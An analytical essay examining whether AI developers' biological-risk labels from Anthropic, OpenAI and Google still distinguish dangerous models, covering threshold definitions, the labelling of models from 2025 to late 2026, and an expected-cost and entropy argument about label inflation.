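# Whether biological-risk labels still distinguish dangerous AI models

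## What the biological-risk labels mean and how they were first applied in 2025

A biological-risk label is a developer's public statement about how much an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer sets a level of ability in advance, tests the model, and then announces that the model has crossed that level, may have crossed it, or will get the same safeguards as a model that has. Three companies issued the first such labels in 2025: Anthropic for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, OpenAI for ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. None had established that its model had crossed the level, and they acted mostly because they could not rule it out. Developers have since treated many more models the same way, which raises the questions of whether a label still helps people identify dangerous models and what a law would forbid if it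 used the label as its limit.

### Why developers set capability thresholds

The ideal measure would be risk, meaning how likely a model is to lead to an attack and how bad the attack would be, but nobody can estimate that reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the usual compromise, the capability threshold. This is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Setting the level early matters because it commits the company before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

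For biology, the relevant ability is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift because the person could find the same information in a library, but one that works out why a beginner's experiment failed may give a good deal.

The first tier of thresholds concerns people with basic technical training because there are so many of them. Anthropic reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that a model able to help them could greatly increase the number of actors capable of this sort of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to keep pace.

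It is less certain how far information alone can help a beginner. The Frontier Model Forum cautioned that an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, which chatbots do not supply. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Claude Opus 4, that it did not know how much hands-on skill matters relative to knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought such skill was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated.

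### Three definitions of nearly the same danger

By May 2025 each of the three companies had a written policy with a first-tier threshold for novice uplift. Anthropic called its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The better-known term ASL-3 refers to the safeguards Anthropic requires once a model reaches CBRN-3. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a threshold named High, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has one named CBRN Uplift Level 1, which is one of Google's Critical Capability Levels.

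| | CBRN-3 | High | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic science or engineering background, such as an undergraduate degree | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| How much help | "Significantly assist" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability |
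| To do what | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Create known biological or chemical threats | Use dual-use scientific protocols towards a mass casualty event |
| Compared with what | Online resources at their 2023 level | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Using no generative AI at all |

Anthropic and OpenAI define the would-be attacker by training, while Google does so by resources. A skilled biologist with no money arguably fits Google's definition but not the other two, and the reverse is true of a well-funded group of engineers. Anthropic assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year to work, and lacks only expertise.

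All three definitions use only an adjective to say how much help counts. The Frontier Model Forum conceded that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave each developer to use its own judgment, which makes results hard to compare between companies. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of particular capabilities that would worry it, but treats the list as sensitive, so the public cannot check a model against it.

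Anthropic's policy also describes the task in two ways. In the summary, it is helping someone create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In the detailed appendix, it is helping someone obtain, produce *or* deploy them, so serious help with a single stage would be enough. OpenAI's definition covers only the creation of known threats; novel ones fall under its higher threshold, Critical.

The last row of the table matters most for what a label can convey. If developers compared each new model with whatever tools people already had, every model would seem to add little, even as the total danger grew. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and gives it as the reason for using a fixed baseline year, but warns that a fixed year may prove too rigid over time. The drawback is that none of the three definitions compares a new model with the previous one. Once a model has actually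 crossed the threshold, any later model that gives a novice as much help has crossed it too, even if it adds nothing to what people could already get. Anthropic also acknowledged that comparing a model with the world of 2023 is hard in practice.

The definitions cover more than biology, but most of the testing is biological. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own on Claude Opus 4 and left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category. The policies have changed since then, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

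### What a threshold sets off, and what a red line would do

When a model reaches a first-tier threshold, its developer must protect it. Anthropic must apply ASL-3, which guards against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. Before general release, an internal body at Google must approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk far enough.

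A company whose model reaches the threshold may still release it once the protections are ready. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommended using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to assess further or add safeguards. Anthropic also committed to withdrawing a model, or even deleting its weights, if it could not protect the model adequately, but expected that this "should rarely be necessary". Google allowed for pausing deployment or development until it had adequate mitigations.

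A red line is stricter than a label. It is a limit on AI systems or their use that a rule forbids anyone to cross, defined so that an outsider can judge whether someone has crossed it. One candidate is "No company may release a model that gives novices significant help with biological weapons." The adjectives in the labels' definitions don't give an outsider a clear way to make that judgment, and developers can publish the same label while knowing quite different things about their models. A legislator might still build such a rule on the labels because developers have already written the definitions and run the tests, and they publish the results.

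### A finding, a precaution and an alert

If a developer finishes testing and concludes that its model gives novices significant uplift, it can report as a finding that the model "has crossed" the threshold.

A precautionary label means only that the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it applies the safeguards as if it had. Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said this might continue for "a substantial period" with models that it could not clear, even though they were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

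At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal group of senior staff reviews the test results together with any other evidence. The policy lists three possible next steps: deciding that the model has crossed the threshold, deciding that it has not, or asking for deeper research. Treating a model as High without deciding whether it has crossed the threshold is not listed, though OpenAI does not present the list as complete.

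An alert is a result on a test that the developer has designed to give early warning. Google defines its alert threshold as a flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan. A model can therefore trigger an alert while still below the level. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model met the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, but the company recorded the level itself as "not reached".

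### Claude Opus 4: threshold not determined

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary safeguards. It then decided, before Claude Opus 4 was ready, to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have these safeguards working before it needed them and to start finding their faults.

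On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2. It described its use of ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" and wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards.

The company's uplift trial shows that the decision was close. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported this as uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its threat analysis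 had indicated that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4's result fell on the acceptable side, but Anthropic judged it too close to rely on. That seems right with groups this small. Anthropic gave both the internet-only score and the Opus 4 score a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. Crudely dividing the extremes gives a ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, which includes both of Anthropic's limits. However, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and Anthropic considers a written plan a much weaker proxy than real work.

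Its other tests pointed in several directions:

- On two long virology tasks, a score under 50% counted towards ruling the threshold out and a score over 80% towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%.
- Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat human experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.
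- A virology test with images had stopped being useful, since even the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the expert average.

The label separated two models released on the same day, and there was a real gap between them in most of the scores. No single result was decisive, and Anthropic weighed all the evidence, including reports from outside testers that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

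### ChatGPT agent: no definitive evidence

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as High, the label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this.

OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could take a model past the High threshold. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each improvement since had looked minor by itself, so a company waiting for one big jump could cross the threshold without noticing. This reasoning is reasonable, but it implies that the first labelled model need not differ much from the last unlabelled one.

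The test results are consistent with this. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the new model did no better than its predecessors, which had all scored above the human average. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median expert. The clearest gain was on ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, chosen by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The new model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

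Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential uplift, above all for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and critical judgment, and that the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings fit poorly with a threshold about novices, although the experts also worried about persistent, resourceful beginners.

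### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: an alert and a precaution together

On 1 August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that tests several hypotheses at once before answering, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. More study was needed to determine whether the model had reached the level itself. The company launched the model with extra safeguards, saying it "cannot rule out" that it had.

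The company declared that the model had reached the "alert threshold" mainly because of expert judgment and the model's general capabilities, rather than a test score. Eight internal and seven external experts probed the model on selected attack scenarios, then estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with its help. They judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. On the company's written questions, the model gave more detailed and sometimes more accurate answers than earlier models, but it did not consistently get a user past every critical step.

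### How the distinctions got lost

Press coverage of Claude Opus 4 blurred the difference between finding a risk and failing to rule one out. The headline of TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* used the word "triggers". Anthropic's own policy describes a capability threshold as a "trigger" for stronger safeguards, so an informed reader could easily take the headline to mean that the model had been found to cross one. In the article, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that evaluators had "found it may be able to assist novices in building bioweapons". The word "may" is fair, but "found" presents a failure to rule out this ability as a result.

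The difference mattered in practice from the start, because Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

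## Which models have been labelled since, and which have not

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 and extended them to most of the models that followed. Since August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released at least 35 models. The biological-risk status of 18 of them is clear, and 17 of those carry a first-tier label or alert. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model.

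### How the count works

The count runs from 1 August 2025 to early December 2026. A release counts as labelled if its developer has said that it crossed the first-tier threshold, may have crossed it, or is being treated as if it had. An alert also counts if the developer could not rule out that the model had reached the level itself. Two products built on the same model count as one release, but an updated version counts separately if the developer assessed it separately.

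A release is "open" if its status has not been established either way, so it may still carry a label. The count leaves out OpenAI's open-weight models (those anyone can download) and all models from xAI, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot. It therefore gives no evidence about whether those models carry a label or whether their developers tested for one.

The main source for Anthropic's models up to February 2026 is the company's *Risk Report* (2026), which classifies its whole range of models as either ASL-2 or ASL-3.

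| Developer | Model | Date | First-tier status | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Aug 2025 | Alert, with extra safeguards | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | Aug 2025 | High | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | Treated as crossed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated | Aug 2026 | High | Treated as crossed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Nov 2026 | High | Found |
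| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | ASL-3 (inferred) | Carried over |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | ASL-3 | Carried over |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | ASL-2 | Not reached |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | ASL-3 | Carried over |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | ASL-3 | Carried over |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-1 | Treated as crossed |
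| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Sept 2026 | CB-1 | Found |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | Nov 2026 | CB-1 (inferred) | Carried over |

"Treated as crossed" means the developer announced the label in those words, without saying it had found the ability. "Carried over" means the model got the label because an earlier model had it.

Two entries are inferences. Anthropic's February list of models includes Opus 4.1 but gives it no level by name. The company's general rule would put it under ASL-3, since it succeeded Opus 4. The newest pair is probably still in the first tier, because a somewhat stronger successor is unlikely to have dropped out of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these safety documents at length, agreed with the company's decision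 not to move the model up to CB-2, the tier for novel weapons, and his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes scores that had risen since the previous version.

### How a label passes from one model to the next

Since May 2025 Anthropic has required ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities are similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It compares them using automated tests and runs the expensive uplift trial only for models below the frontier, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is uncertain.

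So a top model gets the label by default, and a weaker one may need a human trial to avoid it. When Anthropic presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it used the uplift figure and the expert red-teaming result from Opus 4, having repeated neither exercise on the newer model.

This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget. If the company could not clear Opus 4, it is unlikely to clear a stronger model, and a trial would only confirm a decision it had already made. But this approach limits what anyone can learn from the label. The ASL-3 label on Opus 4.6 means that the model is at least about as capable as Opus 4, and Anthropic never established how dangerous Opus 4 was. The company wrote in the same report that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It has not settled the question of hands-on skill, it does not know how capable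 an attacker would be, and its tests are only proxies for the real tasks.

OpenAI also reasoned from precedent when it labelled gpt-5-thinking in August 2025. It compared the decision to the one on ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier and again said that it lacked definitive evidence.

### The label moves down the product range

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 label to the expensive Opus 4 but not to the cheaper Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 got the label that September. Sonnet 4.6 got it too, although Anthropic ranks that model below Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic was applying the label to Opus and Sonnet models but not to Haiku, the smallest of the three sizes.

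OpenAI first gave its High label to a specialised agent, and the label now covers the default model for free ChatGPT users. When OpenAI introduced the GPT-5 family, it named only gpt-5-thinking as High. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the label to all three models in a family: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of Sol and Luna, which also gave free users a new default model.

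OpenAI said it tailored the safeguards to each of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol and Terra run with a new type of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway. OpenAI did not list Luna among the models that have it. The safeguards are therefore a better guide than the label to which of the three OpenAI worries about most.

GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol were both rated High in biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that, of the two, only Astra was rated High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

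### From "treat" to "judge"

Only three of the 17 labels are worded as findings, and all three date from September 2026 or later.

Anthropic's wording has grown firmer. In February 2026 it wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold for helping people who have basic training. In June it wrote of Mythos 5, "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities". By September it wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 short of CB-2 in the same judgment, which it said it held "with some uncertainty".

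OpenAI made a similar change in the same months. It was still "treating" the August versions of GPT-5.6 as High. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, it "determined" that both models "meet" the High threshold, according to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's policy lists that determination as an outcome, but not "treating" a model as High.

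The change of verb is weak evidence that either company changed its mind, and neither drew attention to it. OpenAI's new wording did not come with a jump in ability either. Mowshowitz noted that scores had slipped slightly on the tests for the High level and edged up on those for the Critical level. The most likely explanation is that the case for doubt had been weakening for a year, and by autumn neither company saw much point in keeping the hedge. If so, the precautionary labels of 2025 were more early than wrong, though the labels don't show how early they would have been for each model.

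Anthropic also changed which weapons it assesses. Its 2025 threshold, CBRN-3, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the February report, Anthropic narrowed the analysis to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reasoned that knowledge speeds up the development of these weapons much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, which is held back by access to materials. A Claude model labelled in 2025 and one labelled in late 2026 were therefore not judged against exactly the same threshold.

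### Models without the label

Anthropic's February report is the best record of exceptions because it covers old models as well as new ones. It lists 19 Claude models, going back to Claude 1. Six are under ASL-3, if Opus 4.1 is one of them, and 13 are under ASL-2. All six are among the eight models released since May 2025, and the other two, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, are under ASL-2.

These models lack the label for different reasons. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 and concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-3. It ruled out ASL-3 for most of the older models because they are less capable than Sonnet 4. Models that Anthropic or its customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a special purpose, get the same level as the model they started from. This assumes that fine-tuning has not changed the relevant abilities much. For most of the fine-tuned models, Anthropic wrote that capabilities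 were "presumably similar" to those of the original.

Haiku 4.5 is the most informative exception because it is both recent and unlabelled. On one of the long virology tasks it scored 0.76, better than Sonnet 4 and just below the ASL-3 threshold of 0.8. Anthropic does not rely on a single test, and it still describes the ASL-2 models as adding little catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to them. But if small models improve at anything like the rate of large ones, a successor to Haiku 4.5 could easily reach ASL-3.

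### Looser safeguards, same label

No developer in the count is known to have withdrawn a biological label, though Anthropic had left that possibility open for Opus 4. However, the safeguards that come with a label have loosened.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it routed many biological questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of these questions "sometimes comically" broad. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August so that its filters would stop fewer harmless questions by mistake. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

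A month later, Anthropic made its firmest statement yet that a model had CB-1 abilities. So the blocks became narrower while the label became more definite. Both can happen because a filter can get better at distinguishing a student's question from an attacker's without the model becoming less capable. As a result, nobody can tell from a model's label how strict its safeguards are.

Who is asking also matters. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic was already making such exceptions in February:

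- One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the real-time filters.
- A few hundred other users had exemptions of their own.
- Claude Gov, a version for US government users with security clearances, did not require the filters at all. The most capable model behind it was Sonnet 4.5, which is under ASL-3.

Fable and Mythos count as one here because the label describes what the underlying model can do. The product a customer gets may be much safer than that model or almost as dangerous.

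### Google after Deep Think

The largest gap is in information on Google's later models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the biological alert in August 2025, but it remains unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 did too.

Google DeepMind assessed biological risk in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four domains that the company's framework covers, along with cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed a full report of this kind only for Gemini 3 Pro.

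In cybersecurity, two Gemini models in a row reached Google's alert threshold without Google concluding that either had reached the Critical Capability Level. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that archives and comments on AI companies' documents, the model reached the threshold, "as with Gemini 3 Pro", but was still short of the Critical Capability Level. A biological alert could also persist for several generations, but the cybersecurity results are not evidence that it has.

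Google has also revised the framework twice since Deep Think, in September 2025 and April 2026. The second revision added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the Critical ones. A biological result for a newer Gemini model may therefore refer to a level that did not exist when Google assessed Deep Think.

### Is "most frontier models" accurate?

A flagship here means a model that was at the top of its developer's range when it came out. Every flagship whose status is clear has a label or alert.

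| | Flagships labelled | All releases labelled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 (89%) | 4: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 10: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-Rosalind-6 |
| Google | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 |
| Total | 11 of 11 | 17 of 18 (94%) | 17 |

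These shares could be too high, because it is easier to find a label than to confirm that there isn't one. In the worst case, where all 17 open releases are unlabelled, the total would fall to 17 of 35, or 49%. Anthropic's share would still be a majority, at 8 of 13, but OpenAI's would fall to 8 of 18.

The worst case is very unlikely for Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic kept to its February rule, all four of its unresolved models would have needed ASL-3, unless one was weaker than Opus 4. Several of OpenAI's unresolved models date from the autumn of 2026, when it was already labelling its cheapest models. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, followed in October by *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It would be strange if GPT-6 Astra were below High when GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold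 with slightly lower scores on the relevant tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes biological and chemical safeguards and restricted access for GPT-Rosalind-6, a life sciences model, which also suggests that it was labelled.

The known record for Google covers only one model, from August 2025, which is too little to support a claim about its current models.

It is therefore fair to say that most frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI carry a biological-risk label. This is unproven for the industry as a whole, because it depends on Google's later models and on developers outside the count. The claim would also be false if it covered all the models people can still use. In February 2026, two thirds of the Claude models on Anthropic's list had no label, nearly all of them because they were old.

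## The case that the labels no longer tell dangerous models apart

A warning can help people choose between models only if some models don't have it. Of the 18 recent releases whose status is clear, only Claude Haiku 4.5 lacks one. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models refuse risky biology requests, reports that GPT-5.5 also kept the High label and that Claude Opus 4.8 got safeguards equivalent to ASL-3. Critics can fairly say that the label now means little more than "recent and capable". Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's September model in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), wrote that there is "not much point anymore" in checking for CB-1 unless the model is a Haiku.

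This complaint doesn't require bad faith on anyone's part. A careful developer that weighs its own costs correctly can end up labelling nearly everything.

### Why precaution spreads a label

Suppose a developer has finished a model and cannot tell whether it is dangerous. An unneeded label costs c, which covers the extra safeguards, the harmless questions they block and the customers who give up. A missed label costs M, the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. Labelling has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because the developer wastes c only if the model is harmless. Leaving the label off has an expected cost of pM. Labelling is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

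p > c / (c + M)

If M is 100 times c, the cutoff is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Nobody knows the real ratio. A mass-casualty attack would do vastly more harm than 100 sets of filters, but the developer has to discount M because the chance that someone uses this particular model in a successful attack is small. Under a ban, c would be the loss of the whole model, so the cutoff would be much higher.

With a 1% cutoff, the developer has to be about 99% sure that a model is safe before leaving the label off. If the developer starts out thinking that one in five models of this kind is dangerous, the odds of danger are 1 to 4. To lower them to 1 to 100, it needs a test result that is 25 times likelier to come from a safe model than from a dangerous one. Trials with ten people per group are unlikely to produce such a result, and so are tests on which almost every new model scores high.

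According to *BioTIER*, Google put precautionary mitigations on both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it placed them below the Critical Capability Level. *BioTIER* also reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's biological alert threshold.

Each of these decisions can be right by itself, but c covers only the developer's costs and leaves out an extra label's effect on all the others. In *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019) suggest, as a reasonable speculation rather than a measured effect, that each additional warning makes people less likely to attend to the earlier ones. If they are right, a developer that follows the rule will apply more labels than is best for the public, much as a factory that doesn't pay for the damage from its smoke will emit too much of it.

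Critics who point out that the label has stopped being informative often want the safeguards too, and the two positions are compatible. In the same review, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for declining to put Mythos 5.1 in a higher tier for manipulating people, and argued that the company must treat the model as that dangerous until it can show otherwise. He was applying to another risk the same rule that made the CB-1 check pointless.

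### How much a label can tell anyone

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, makes it possible to put a number on the loss. If a share p of models is dangerous, the uncertainty about one picked at random is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is already known has zero. The information in a label is how much less uncertain people are about which models are dangerous once they know which ones carry it.

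In an invented case, 4 of 20 models are dangerous. Before any labelling, the uncertainty about whether a random model is dangerous is 0.72 bits. The developer then labels 6 models, including all 4 dangerous ones, so the 14 without a label are certain to be safe. Two in three of the labelled models are dangerous, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty within that group, but a random model falls in it only 30% of the time. The average uncertainty therefore drops to about 0.28 bits, which means the label provides roughly 0.45 bits of information. The table gives the same calculation for wider labelling and for a case where most of the models are dangerous.

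| Dangerous models, out of 20 | Models labelled | Chance that a labelled model is dangerous | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6, including all 4 | 67% | 0.45 bits |
| 4 | 18, including all 4 | 22% | 0.03 bits |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | None |
| 18 | Exactly those 18 | 100% | 0.47 bits |

With 18 of 20 models labeled and 4 dangerous, learning that a model has the label raises the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 22%. The label's only remaining use is to rule out the two models that don't have it.

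The developer may still be right to label 18 models. That wastes 14 labels, at a cost of 14c, while labelling only 6 wastes 2, at a cost of 2c. But labelling only 6 risks missing a dangerous model, which would cost 100c. Once that risk exceeds about 12%, labelling 18 has the lower expected cost, even though it loses more than nine tenths of the information.

The last row is the best evidence against the critics' view. 18 of the 20 models have the label there too, and it separates the dangerous ones from the rest without error. The number of labels is the same as in the case with 4 dangerous models, so wide use alone does not prove inflation. Models have become much more capable since May 2025, and most of the new ones may well deserve the label.

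Critics can still point out that the share of models with a label limits how much the label can reveal, however accurate it is. When 17 models in 18 have the label, the limit is 0.31 bits, compared with a full bit when half of them do. The label reaches 0.31 bits only if exactly those 17 models are dangerous. The perfect sorting in the last row also requires the developer to know which models are dangerous, and for most of the real labels, the developers wrote that they didn't know.

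Even a perfectly accurate label gives only a minimum level of risk. Robinson and colleagues describe an ideal system in which every product above some risk level carries a warning. If the risks above that level vary widely, a buyer still cannot tell whether a product is just over the line or many times as dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 has the same first-tier status as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from nine months earlier. Yet Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a separate concern from helping novices. It also gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 tighter biology safeguards than the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic evidently considers some of its models more dangerous than others in ways the first-tier label doesn't show.

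### How a label becomes inherited

Anthropic's argument for the CB-1 label in its Mythos 5.1 system card is very short. The company wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than previous models, which it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 abilities.

After reporting the automated tests for this threshold, Anthropic concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" it, which is weaker than the "we judge" in the same document's summary. The September label is therefore less of a finding than the summary suggests, and it rests partly on a precaution that Anthropic took about older and weaker models.

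Anthropic explained why it doesn't investigate further. When a model passes a threshold but the safeguards are already in place, it wrote, "we may spend less time discussing" whether the model has crossed it.

The cost rule also implies that a sensible developer will stop testing as its models become more likely to be dangerous, unless it has a reason to test beyond choosing safeguards. Suppose a perfect test costs t, the safeguards cost c, and the model has probability p of being dangerous. A developer that has already decided to label the model gains from the test only if the model turns out to be harmless, because it can then drop the safeguards and save c. The test is therefore worth running only if t is less than the expected saving, (1 − p)c. As models get stronger, p rises and this saving shrinks. At p = 0.9, even a perfect test must cost less than a tenth of c.

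The public would like to know when models crossed the threshold. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, each a bit stronger than the last, and only the fourth and fifth can really help a novice. If the first got a precautionary label and the rest inherited it, all five carry the same label, and nothing records when the change happened. Later models can reasonably inherit the label if the first was over the threshold. If nobody settled whether it was, as with Claude Opus 4, the inherited labels add no evidence beyond the first.

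An inherited label is also easy to predict. Anyone who knows that a new Claude model outperforms Opus 4 on general benchmarks can guess its first-tier status before Anthropic announces it. The 0.31-bit limit is generous because it assumes that people know nothing about a model until they see the label. People who follow AI will already know roughly how capable the model is, so the label adds almost nothing for them.

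OpenAI has also shifted its attention to the higher thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper comparing the companies' definitions, notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 presents the biological tests as a way to rule out Critical. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's latest work, is almost entirely about CB-2. It covers CB-1 in a note because Anthropic already treats several of its models as having that ability.

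It has also become harder to say what would make a label wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold. An outsider who thinks a model is mislabeled therefore has no agreed test result to cite.

The written definitions don't settle which models are dangerous either. The same paper reports Anthropic's admission that "many models already" meet its higher threshold if the wording is taken "at face value". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz says he expects a leading company whose model technically crosses a threshold in some harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic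 and OpenAI have used this freedom well so far, though he would like them to honour thresholds even when doing so seems silly.

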